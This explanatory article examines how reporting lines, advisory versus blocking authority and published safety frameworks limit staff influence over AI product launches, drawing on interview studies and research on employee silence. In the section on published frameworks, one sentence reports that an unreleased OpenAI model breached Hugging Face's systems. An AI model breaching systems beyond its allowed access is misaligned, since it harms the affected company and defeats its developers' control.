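# How company hierarchy limits engineers' influence over privacy and safety in AI product launches

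## Who decides whether an AI product is released

The engineers, testers and safety staff who work most closely with an artificial intelligence (AI) product are often the first to notice that it leaks personal data or gives dangerous advice, but the managers and executives above them usually decide whether and when to release it anyway. How much staff can influence that decision depends on who reports to whom, what happens to employees who bring bad news, and who has the formal power to stop a launch. Psychologists have studied this as a problem of speaking up at work, and lawyers as a problem of whistleblowing. Journalists, courts and regulators have documented cases at firms including Uber, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

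### From the engineer to the board

Companies divide the work of releasing a product in different ways, but suppose one is adding memory to its chat assistant so that the assistant can recall what a customer told it months earlier. During testing, an engineer finds that a certain kind of question makes the assistant give one customer's home address to another about once in two thousand tries.

The engineer tells the team lead, who assigns the team's work and writes the engineer's performance review. A team lead with enough time could assign two people to fix the leak, and no one more senior would hear about it. But the launch is nine days away, so the team lead goes to the product manager, who is responsible for what the feature does and when it ships. The product manager's own manager may have promised that date to the sales department. These people make up the engineer's *reporting line*,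 the chain of managers who handle an employee's work, pay and complaints, so the engineer complains to the same people who set the engineer's pay.

The feature must also pass a *launch review*, a set of checks before release whose results a person or group rules on. Privacy reviewers ask what data the assistant stores, for how long, and who can see it. Lawyers ask whether the feature breaks a law or a contract. Safety reviewers try to make the assistant misbehave and record how often they succeed. They may belong to a *responsible-AI team*, the staff who find and reduce the harms of the company's AI products. The reviewers' findings go to an executive, who might be the head of product or, for a large launch, the chief executive. The board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, hears about few launches, and may hear about those only after the executive has decided.

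A warning also loses detail as it moves up the hierarchy. The engineer has a test log with forty examples, the privacy reviewer has a paragraph, and the executive may have one line on a slide that reads "low-frequency data issue, fix planned". That line is accurate, but it gives the executive little idea that a stranger could be reading out someone's address.

### Advice and the power to stop a launch

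Someone in this chain holds the *decision right*, the recognised authority to settle a question such as whether the product ships. Everyone else has less authority. Reviewers in an *advisory role* can recommend against a release but cannot stop it, while those with *blocking authority* can stop or delay it until the team fixes the problem.

If the privacy reviewer can only advise, they write "recommend delay" in the launch document. The product manager weighs that against the launch date and, without breaking any rule, ships with a note to fix the address leak next quarter. If the reviewer can block the launch, the product manager must either fix the leak or find someone senior enough to overrule the reviewer and explain to that person why the fix can wait. The block shifts the burden of persuasion from the reviewer to the product manager, who usually has to make the case in writing. A chief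 executive can lift most blocks, but doing so takes effort and tends to leave a record of who was responsible.

Companies have reasons to give few people the power to delay or block a release. A reviewer who loses nothing when a product is delayed may ask for too many delays, and a product team that expects to lose every dispute with reviewers may start hiding things from them. Someone also has to weigh a small risk of harm against the product's benefits, and a privacy specialist assesses only the risk.

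Who a reviewer reports to can undermine their formal authority to block a launch. If they report to the product's manager, that manager sets their pay, can reassign them, and looks good when the product ships on time. A reviewer in that position may hold blocking authority for years and never use it. A reviewer who reports separately, to the general counsel or a head of safety, risks a quarrel with a colleague but not a bad appraisal from the manager whose launch they block. In interviews, some practitioners describe the weaker position of reviewers who report to the product's manager.

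Assigning risk assessment to a separate team also has drawbacks, and accounts differ on whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disbanded such a team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that in late July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which judged whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

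Spreading such work across teams can avoid a situation in which a central team that is not close to the models writes warnings that are filed and not acted on. The Next Web also raised the objections that no single team then has a complete view, and that people inside the teams shipping the product make the judgement. OpenAI's reply addresses the second of these objections more than the first. If the risk leads work beside the product engineers but report to the head of safety, they can learn from that contact and keep some independence. The arrangement would be much more worrying if they reported to the head of the product.

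### The four steps of a warning

For an employee to change a release because of a risk, they have to notice the risk and raise it, and their warning has to reach the person who decides. That person then has to act on it by delaying the release, fixing the problem, narrowing the launch or cancelling it.

A small calculation helps to show how the steps combine. The numbers are made up for illustration and are not an estimate of how any company performs. Let the chances of success at the four steps be 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, each one counting only the cases that got through the step before. The chance that a risk changes the release is their product:

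0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072

Suppose that out of 1,000 risks, staff notice 800 and raise 400. The decision-maker hears of 240, and 72 of the original 1,000, or about 7%, change a release. If a campaign to get people to speak up increased the share of noticed risks that staff raise from 50% to 90%, they would raise 720. At the same rates as before, the decision-maker would hear of 432, and about 130, or 13%, would change a release. Even if staff raised every risk they noticed, only 14.4% would change a release.

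Because the chances multiply, raising a step to a given level helps more if that step started lower. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the result by 1.8, while going from 0.3 to 0.9 at the last step would triple it, to nearly 22%. With other starting numbers, improving the second step could help most, so the example doesn't show where real companies lose their warnings. It shows that a company can have observant engineers who speak frankly and still release products with most of the risks they found.

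The arithmetic leaves out that the steps probably affect each other. Employees who have seen three warnings lead to nothing may not raise a fourth, so a low chance of success at the last step can lower the chance at the second. The arithmetic also leaves out that a warning can change nothing without being a failure. The engineer may be wrong about the danger, or the executive, who has the right to decide, may hear the whole case, judge the risk small and accept it.

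Much of the research on hierarchy concerns the second step. *Employee voice* means raising a concern or suggestion at work with someone who could act on it. *Employee silence* means holding back a concern one has, as when an engineer notices the address leak but decides to let the reviewers find it. Failing to notice the leak does not count as silence.

Whether people speak up depends partly on *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members will not be punished or ridiculed for doing so. It can vary widely between teams in the same company. *Safety culture* is broader and covers the habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk in practice, including which deadlines it postpones when a test fails. Employees often fear *retaliation*, which is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern.

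*Whistleblowing* is when an insider tells someone who can act, such as the company's own board or an outside regulator, about wrongdoing or danger. It overlaps with employee voice, but the word usually implies something more serious than a suggestion, and often that the ordinary reporting line has failed or looks unsafe.

### Who signs off under the published frameworks

Outsiders rarely see a launch review. The nearest public equivalent is the *safety framework*, a company's published rules on which model risks it tests for and who approves release. These documents cover only the most severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The leaked home address is far less severe and would go through the ordinary review. The frameworks are still useful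 here because they set out who advises, who decides and who can object for the releases where a company has the most reason to be careful.

OpenAI's current rules for release decisions predate that document, which refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The company was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a replacement is on the way. The other two documents in the table are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026).

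| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | How staff can report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Board of directors | Any employee, through the company's policy on raising concerns |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case; otherwise they receive the decision | Anonymously or by name, with a choice of recipients |
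| Google DeepMind | Not named | "The appropriate governance function" | Not named | No channel in the governance section |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an almost purely advisory role. It reads one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards around it, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A committee of the board can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them, but this helps only if the board learns of the disagreement in time.

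The same framework also sets rules in advance, which are stronger than advice. A model at the "High" level of capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. OpenAI acted on such a rule in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had determined that its unreleased model Astra presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, and that its policy committed it to pausing development at that point. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Before the announcement, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach.

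This is fair evidence that a written threshold can stop work that an advisory group has no power to stop, but weaker evidence about who inside the company can stop it. A threshold binds leaders only as long as they accept the finding that a model has crossed it. Somebody had to judge that Astra was at or near the threshold, and The Next Web noted in August that OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

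At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer comes closer to holding blocking authority. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether the company has assessed the risks well enough and what that means for its plans. The policy's procedures contain no rule for resolving disagreements between the two. They make this joint decision for the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, not for every launch. Anthropic may publish a separate risk analysis for a model released between reports if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

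The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve it when the company's case for going ahead rests heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger to what other developers' models already pose. Requiring their approval here is sensible because any company in a competitive race can make this argument, and the people leading those companies are poorly placed to judge it.

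Anthropic also sets out the most detailed route for staff who think the company has broken its own policy. They can complain anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they must also be able to take it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all such complaints, including those it finds unsubstantiated. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports without redactions, so they could notice if the public version leaves out something important. These measures strengthen the second and third steps of a warning, but the fourth still depends on the judgement of the chief executive and the officer, or on a board willing to step in.

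Anthropic's rules for deciding whether to release a model have loosened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since the February 2026 rewrite, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In other circumstances, an employee who wants to stop a release has less of a fixed rule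 to cite than in 2025 and must rely more on persuasion.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly releases models that reach its risk thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but it does not identify who makes that decision. In the framework's single paragraph on governance, Google DeepMind describes responsibilities as clearly defined and allocated across the organisation, with procedures for escalating problems. A member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called this section thin because it leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may well have precise internal rules on both, but an outsider cannot check whether it followed them, and an engineer who wanted to raise a warning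 would have to learn from colleagues whom to convince.

These gaps are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance. This is 55 percentage points above the median, the widest gap of the four areas examined. Most companies have therefore not adopted better rules on who decides that others in the industry have already published.

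The results on leadership were lower still, with a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto.

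Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both have frameworks, which are among the twelve compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their zero for an executive risk officer shows that neither document included this useful post at the end of 2025, but it does not show who approves releases at either company.

The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues list this as a limit of their method because a firm may behave better or worse than its document. The scores also predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the wording of these frameworks has begun to matter legally. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to give staff a way to report dangers. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. What would count as a violation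 remains legally unclear, and the vaguer the framework, the harder a violation would be to prove.

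## What AI developers say about their own influence

Much of what outsiders know about the everyday products that safety frameworks leave out comes from interviews with the people who build and review them. Researchers have asked AI developers, privacy engineers and responsible-AI staff which risks they work on, which they leave alone, and what happens when they ask for changes.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All were building AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions with other software. One agent handled bank transactions, and another answered questions about credit cards. Fifteen developers described limited ownership of some risks in their products. Twenty-two said that reducing risk added engineering costs, ten said it competed with business priorities,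 and nine said time pressure had got in the way. The developers generally tried to reduce a risk when it threatened the product's success.

Lee and colleagues had the developers rank risks to learn why they put some ahead of others. Before the interview, each developer picked the three principles that worried them most for their product from a list of eight, which included fairness, accountability, and privacy and security. They also rated how relevant the risks under each principle were. Lee and colleagues then drew five risks at random from those the developer had rated relevant. During the interview, the developer ranked the five by importance on a shared online board and explained the order. The useful result is the reasons the developers gave, since they ranked different sets of risks and their rankings can't be combined into a single list of priorities.

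When prioritizing risks, 14 developers considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, and 13 whether it would discourage people from using the agent. Twelve considered how severe a failure would be after deployment, 11 considered legal or financial penalties, and nine considered what clients or current business plans required. Privacy risks can rank high on these criteria. One developer prioritized the exposure of personal data to outside tools because clients worried about it. Another postponed addressing the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, which was "much longer along the road map, not right now". By this logic, the leaked home address in the earlier example would get higher priority if a large client complained about it.

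Developers also tended to rank a risk lower when the fix looked easy, and higher when nobody quite understood how to fix it. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but a risk that is easy to fix remains until someone fixes it. A problem marked "fix planned" on an executive's slide could be one of these unfixed risks.

The counts show how many developers raised a theme in an open conversation, so a developer who did not mention deadlines may still have faced them. The interviews covered only one employer, IBM. It had an AI ethics board and internal governance tools, but Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these dealt with agents. Lee conducted every interview while working at IBM Research, and the three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees. They settled on the themes in discussion with co-authors from outside the company, which guards against a biased reading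 of the transcripts, but developers may still have been reluctant to tell a colleague that a manager had dismissed a warning.

### Noticing the risk

Developers may leave a risk unaddressed because they do not see it, because they think it is someone else's job, or because they see it and cannot act. Training would help those who do not see the risk, but it would do little for those who see it and cannot get the time to fix it.

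The best evidence that developers overlook risks comes from an earlier study with the same lead author. *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good* (Lee, Gao and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 companies who had worked on privacy in consumer AI products. The interviewers asked what privacy meant for one product, without suggesting any dangers specific to AI. Fourteen practitioners talked about leaks and unauthorised access, and ten about data that could identify a person. They did not bring up attacks that reconstruct personal data from a finished model, which researchers had already documented. Eighteen mentioned company-wide privacy training, but many found it too generic to help with their products, and one engineer got "nothing but a general concept" from it. Lee and colleagues concluded that awareness was limited, though they allowed that company procedures might never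 have prompted people to think about such attacks.

Interviews from the summer of 2024 weaken this explanation. *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher et al., 2025) reports on interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe. Many of them already knew that a model can memorise and repeat its training data, and they cited examples from recent research. All were technical staff, and 13 held doctorates, so they were probably better informed than the mixed group of designers, engineers and researchers in the 2024 study.

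They did not agree on which risks mattered most. Klymenko and colleagues asked them to rank five kinds of privacy risk by urgency:

- poor management of the data behind a model
- memorisation and leakage of that data
- misuse of a model, for example to make deepfakes
- unintended later use of what people type into it
- deliberate attacks that extract information from it

The 25 developers produced 23 different orders. Five items can be arranged in 120 ways, and the number of different orders that 25 people would produce on average by ranking at random is

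120 × (1 − (119/120)²⁵) ≈ 22.7

The developers' rankings of the risks varied about as much as random ones would. The average positions were also close together, from 2.72 for misuse to 3.28 for deliberate attacks, where 3 would mean no preference. Some developers ranked a risk low because an attacker would need skill to exploit it, others because they believed solutions already existed. One pointed out that people at different levels of a company's hierarchy have different priorities. An engineer who thinks a leak is urgent therefore cannot assume that a colleague agrees, and a product manager who hears from both may reasonably conclude that the experts are divided.

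At IBM, 14 of the 35 developers named leaks of intellectual property or personal data as a risk of their agents. They said much less about job losses or the wider effects on users' privacy. Lee and colleagues warn against inferring that developers were unaware of these harms. The company's ways of identifying risks focused on the product's usefulness, adoption and deployment, and gave developers few chances to raise other concerns. Nine developers said they had little besides their own judgement to rely on, including one who had "zero resources available".

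Developers probably neglect some unfamiliar attacks, and some harms that fall outside the product, because they don't notice them. This explains much less of the neglect of ordinary leaks of personal data, since people in all three groups talked about those. But both studies led by Lee recruited people with experience of this work, so less experienced developers may miss more.

### Whose job it is

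The limited ownership that 15 IBM developers described includes both declining responsibility and lacking the authority to fix a problem. One developer of a financial agent took responsibility for making its output as reproducible as possible, but said that when that failed, it was "basically the organization's responsibility", and that regulation was "not really my concern". Another developer's agent relied on a tool from a different team, whose code had introduced a security vulnerability. This developer wanted the vulnerability fixed but had no say over the other team's code. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's own team had to look for workarounds.

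In the 2024 study, only five of the 35 practitioners said they left privacy to another team. The difference between five and 15 may mean little, because the earlier interviews were about privacy alone, while the IBM interviews covered every risk of agents, which often combine parts from several teams.

Klymenko and colleagues asked the AI developers they interviewed who is ultimately responsible for protecting privacy in AI. Nine named governments and regulators, eight the companies that provide AI, four the users, and four universities and other academic institutions. None named developers, although one participant argued elsewhere in the interview that developers should be "responsible for what they are doing". The question was about society at large, so the answers are only weak evidence of how people behave at work.

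*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in the field. Responsible-AI staff generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but some teams treated the work as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all of it, including parts that only the product team had the expertise to do. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company, including the director's part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

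Dividing up the work can be reasonable, since few engineers can interpret data-protection law. In the 2024 study, 11 of the 35 practitioners turned to privacy or legal experts. But an engineer may leave a leak for reviewers to catch when those reviewers see only what the product team shows them. Both developers and responsible-AI staff say that developers see some risks as someone else's job, so this claim is well supported. The attitude seems to come more from how companies assign work than from indifference.

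### Knowing about a risk and being unable to act

Some developers cannot act because no good fix exists. Thirteen of the IBM developers struggled because mature controls for agents did not exist yet. Seventeen worried that the available controls gave inconsistent results, often because the controls also relied on language models, for example to check another model's work. Other controls removed useful capabilities, such as tools the agent could call, and 12 developers described a trade-off between safety and performance. One developer described the disclaimer their team had resorted to as "a crappy solution".

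Klymenko and colleagues also showed the European developers 19 protections. The developers were generally familiar with most of them but reported little real-world use beyond a few, such as anonymisation. Several praised differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an outsider cannot tell whether a given person's data went into a result, but said it was hard to keep the result useful. Others considered homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, slow and expensive. One developer thought companies could deal with memorisation well if they chose to use the available techniques and were not "in a hurry to push out models".

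Because of technical limits like these, the surest way to stop an agent from leaking data may be to let it see less data. That makes the agent less useful, so an engineer who wants the restriction needs the agreement of whoever has the authority to decide.

Career incentives make that agreement harder to ask for. Seven of the practitioners whom Lee and colleagues interviewed for the 2024 study said that pressing for privacy did not fit well with how companies reward people. A technical lead said that those who did the work properly finished less and "get promoted slower than their peers". An engineer said that companies rewarded fast, punctual delivery, so privacy became an afterthought. Only three practitioners spoke of feeling powerless. One, a designer, described a disconnect between what individual staff could say and who made the decisions. The low number may not mean that the others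 had much power, since people whose promotion depends on shipping may leave a problem alone without being told to.

In the same interviews, regulation and company policy motivated the privacy work of 19 of the 35 practitioners, while five mentioned a personal wish to build socially responsible AI. One researcher said that a product whose team had not thought enough about privacy would probably fail its privacy review. The authority to block a product can therefore change what a team does before the review. But six practitioners said that compliance also discouraged anything beyond the minimum. When a lead designer argued for more than the rules required, co-workers resisted because the product was already compliant. A software engineer had the opposite complaint, that cautious colleagues could use privacy to defeat new ideas because it is so hard to argue against, which suggests that people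 who want to slow down do prevail in some teams.

Privacy engineers, who build privacy protections into products and review other people's designs, describe similar conflicts. *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Rao Narla and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 27 of them in the United States. Many felt that they were defending users' data against short-term goals, such as releasing features quickly or collecting more data. One called it "almost like a political struggle". Some said that privacy got attention only after an incident or a regulator's inquiry. Their managers mostly judged them informally, in some cases by the absence of incidents, which is hard to credit to a particular engineer.

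The department these engineers worked in affected what they could achieve. Those in legal departments could invoke regulation but struggled to get technical changes made, while those in engineering departments could influence a system's design more easily but found it harder to win the lawyers' approval. A separate reporting line gives a reviewer independence but may therefore reduce their influence over the design. Samarin and colleagues cite earlier work by Bamberger and Mulligan, who interviewed 53 corporate privacy officers and similarly found that organisations had better privacy outcomes when they placed experts with personal responsibility for privacy inside their business units.

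Several of the privacy engineers took their concerns straight to executives, who then revised policies or provided more resources. This is evidence that concerns raised with senior management can have an effect. However, Samarin and colleagues do not report how often this worked or failed, and a revised policy may come too late for the product that prompted the complaint. They also studied privacy engineering in general, not just for AI products.

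### Responsible-AI staff without authority

The plainest accounts of having no authority come from responsible-AI staff. Rakova and colleagues (2021) studied what helped and hindered responsible-AI work inside companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises the major obstacles they found as weak decision-making structures without accountability and projects chosen haphazardly and reactively.

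In 2023, Ali and colleagues described responsible-AI staff who relied on diplomacy because they could not require product teams to do anything. Teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launch, so even a welcome suggestion left teams rushing to act on it. Staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the responsible-AI team if it got in the way of a launch.

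Companies also judged product teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and responsible-AI staff had to argue in the same terms. At a company that depended on keeping users engaged, one intern's team had to find convincing evidence that allowing harmful activity would lose the company more money than restraining it. He saw no evidence that convincing during his time there. He also had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations like this are especially damaging to people without formal authority, because their influence depends on knowing whom to talk to.

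Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did this work at eight companies between February and July 2023. Some companies had introduced formal release procedures with several checkpoints and named reviewers. Staff there could insist on essential changes before a release, which gave them more influence than persuasion alone. Still, interviewees generally had much more control over measuring harms than over fixing them, because fixes may take time and compete with the product's other goals, while measurement seldom interferes with other people's work. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, one scientist who worked on a major launch with three months to go recalled the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

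Many of the interviewees did not object to their advisory role. They thought their main contribution was accurate information, and that they lacked the background to make final product decisions. One was frustrated when teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. So even when a responsible-AI team rarely changes a release, some of its members may think the system is working as it should.

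Staff had most success when they presented a harm as a legal problem or a product fault. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues argue that this approach neglects harms that no existing or likely law covers and that do not count as product faults. The 2026 IBM interviews suggest that this limitation persists at least at one company, because developers there also judged risks largely by product success when they ranked them themselves.

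Outside experts also have trouble getting organisations to act on their advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in which 80% said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not implement. The figure is a share of auditors, so it does not show what proportion of recommendations went unimplemented.

### How common the problem is

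Interviews with 25 or 35 people can explain how staff lose influence, but not how often it happens. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software, in many roles and countries and not only on AI. 123 said that their employer's software had ethical problems, and privacy was the most common subject when respondents gave details. The survey included further questions for this group, though a few people skipped some of them.

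| Answer from respondents who saw ethical problems | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt that the employer valued their opinions on these problems | 61% |
| Rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues | 19% |
| Were rarely or never able to intervene | 25% |
| Said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the final product | 27% |

Most of these respondents therefore believed they had at least some influence, a more positive result than the interviews suggested. People who spoke up more often also tended to report more influence (rank correlation 0.585, where 1 is a perfect match). The survey cannot show whether speaking up gives people influence or whether being ignored discourages them from speaking up. Its respondents came from a paid online panel and judged their own influence. Influence on the final product could also mean anything from a reworded notice to a cancelled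 launch.

The kind of concern probably matters as well, since an engineer can presumably get a confusing consent form rewritten more easily than a military contract cancelled. Olson and colleagues contrast their survey with *It's About Power* (2023), in which Widder and colleagues left "ethical concern" undefined. The answers included objections to military uses, surveillance and manipulative advertising. Widder and colleagues found that dealing with a concern often depended on individuals taking the initiative despite organisational barriers, and that insecure finances limited what people could do.

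The survey and the interviews also differ on who finds it hardest to speak up. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said staff from marginalised backgrounds faced more pressure when they raised problems. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they shared their views with senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to report an effect on the product. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South, so differences between countries and workplaces could explain much of the survey result.

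These studies include only people who agreed to talk about their work. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. Klymenko and colleagues wrote to more than 150 developers on LinkedIn, interviewed 17 of them, and added eight personal contacts or referrals. They sent the questions in advance, which may have encouraged careful answers. Google partly funded their study and employed three of the six authors. The bias could run in either direction, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, while those who have seen the most serious failures may be under the strictest non-disclosure agreements. The studies also rely on what staff said about their own work, without launch records or accounts from the managers who made the decisions.

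Fear may have kept others away. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the AI ethics work at his company and later left it. He expected to have to become a whistleblower if a problem surfaced around a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he did. Researchers have studied this worry at greater length in other industries.

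## Why employees stay silent and what happens to those who report

Employees who hold back a concern usually leave no record of it, so researchers mostly have to ask them about it afterwards. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise something important with a boss.

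About half of these employees said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work, and nearly a quarter said they were not. The rest could speak up only to certain people or about certain subjects, typically a specific task rather than how the organisation was run. Thirty-five per cent had kept quiet about problems with the organisation's processes or performance, 22.5% about a policy or decision they disagreed with, and 20% about an ethical issue or unfairness. Most gave more than one reason.

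| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that it would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
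| Fear of hurting or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive immediate boss | 20% |

Fear of a bad label is near the top of this table, and formal punishment is near the bottom. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label may matter so much because coworkers who regard an engineer as a troublemaker may take an ordinary question as an attack. They share less with the engineer and are slower to help, so the engineer's work gets worse, which then seems to justify a poor appraisal. A rule that forbids retaliatory dismissal can't make coworkers cooperate. Milliken and colleagues call this sequence speculative because they inferred it from what people feared and did not observe it.

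Employees also learned what was safe to say by watching each other. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed co-workers knew about the same issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. A manager may therefore hear nothing about a problem the whole team knows about.

All 40 were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study of how people raise problems with their superiors. The share who had kept quiet might differ in another group, so the reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages.

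### Weighing the risk of speaking up

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to speak up to a calculation of expected costs and benefits. In a simple version, an employee speaks up if

p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that the warning changes something, B is how much the employee values that change, q is the chance that speaking up harms the employee, and C is how bad that harm would be. Suppose an engineer values a fix at 10 and gives the warning a 20% chance of working, so the expected benefit is 2. The engineer also sees a 10% chance of career damage worth 50, an expected cost of 5, and stays silent.

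If the company halves the risk of career damage, the expected cost falls to 2.5, which is still more than the expected benefit of 2. If it instead doubles the chance that a warning works, the expected benefit rises to 4, which is still less than the original cost of 5. The engineer speaks up only if the company does both. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a company can improve its protections against retaliation and still hear no more warnings than before. The formula also leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily recall examples that confirm their fear, so Milliken and colleagues think frightened employees may overestimate the danger of speaking up.

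Other research supports the idea that people who expect to have no influence say less. In three studies described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. The studies were a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers, and a survey of employees across many industries. An experiment can test whether powerlessness causes silence or the other way around, which Olson and colleagues' survey of software workers could not.

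### Unspoken rules and psychological safety

Employees may also keep quiet when no one has threatened them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation, followed by surveys, to study beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. Detert and Edmondson identified five of them:

- The boss will feel personally criticised if someone finds fault with a project the boss is attached to.
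- A person needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

Most of these are reasonable manners in an ordinary disagreement, but they can do harm when a launch is nine days away. An engineer who followed all five after finding the home-address leak would gather more evidence, tell the team lead in private, and let the lead decide whether to tell anyone more senior. Gathering evidence of a rare fault is slow. If the leak appears once in 2,000 tries, an engineer needs about 6,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

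Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people who are reluctant to speak up do not always feel afraid, and that speaking up can seem "wrong or out of place". So even a manager who has never punished anyone for raising concerns may have to ask directly for bad news.

Employees speak up more in some teams than in others. Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She measured psychological safety by asking members, for example, whether their team held mistakes against people. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and this helped to explain why they performed better. Once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own ability was not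 associated with learning. The results are correlations, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

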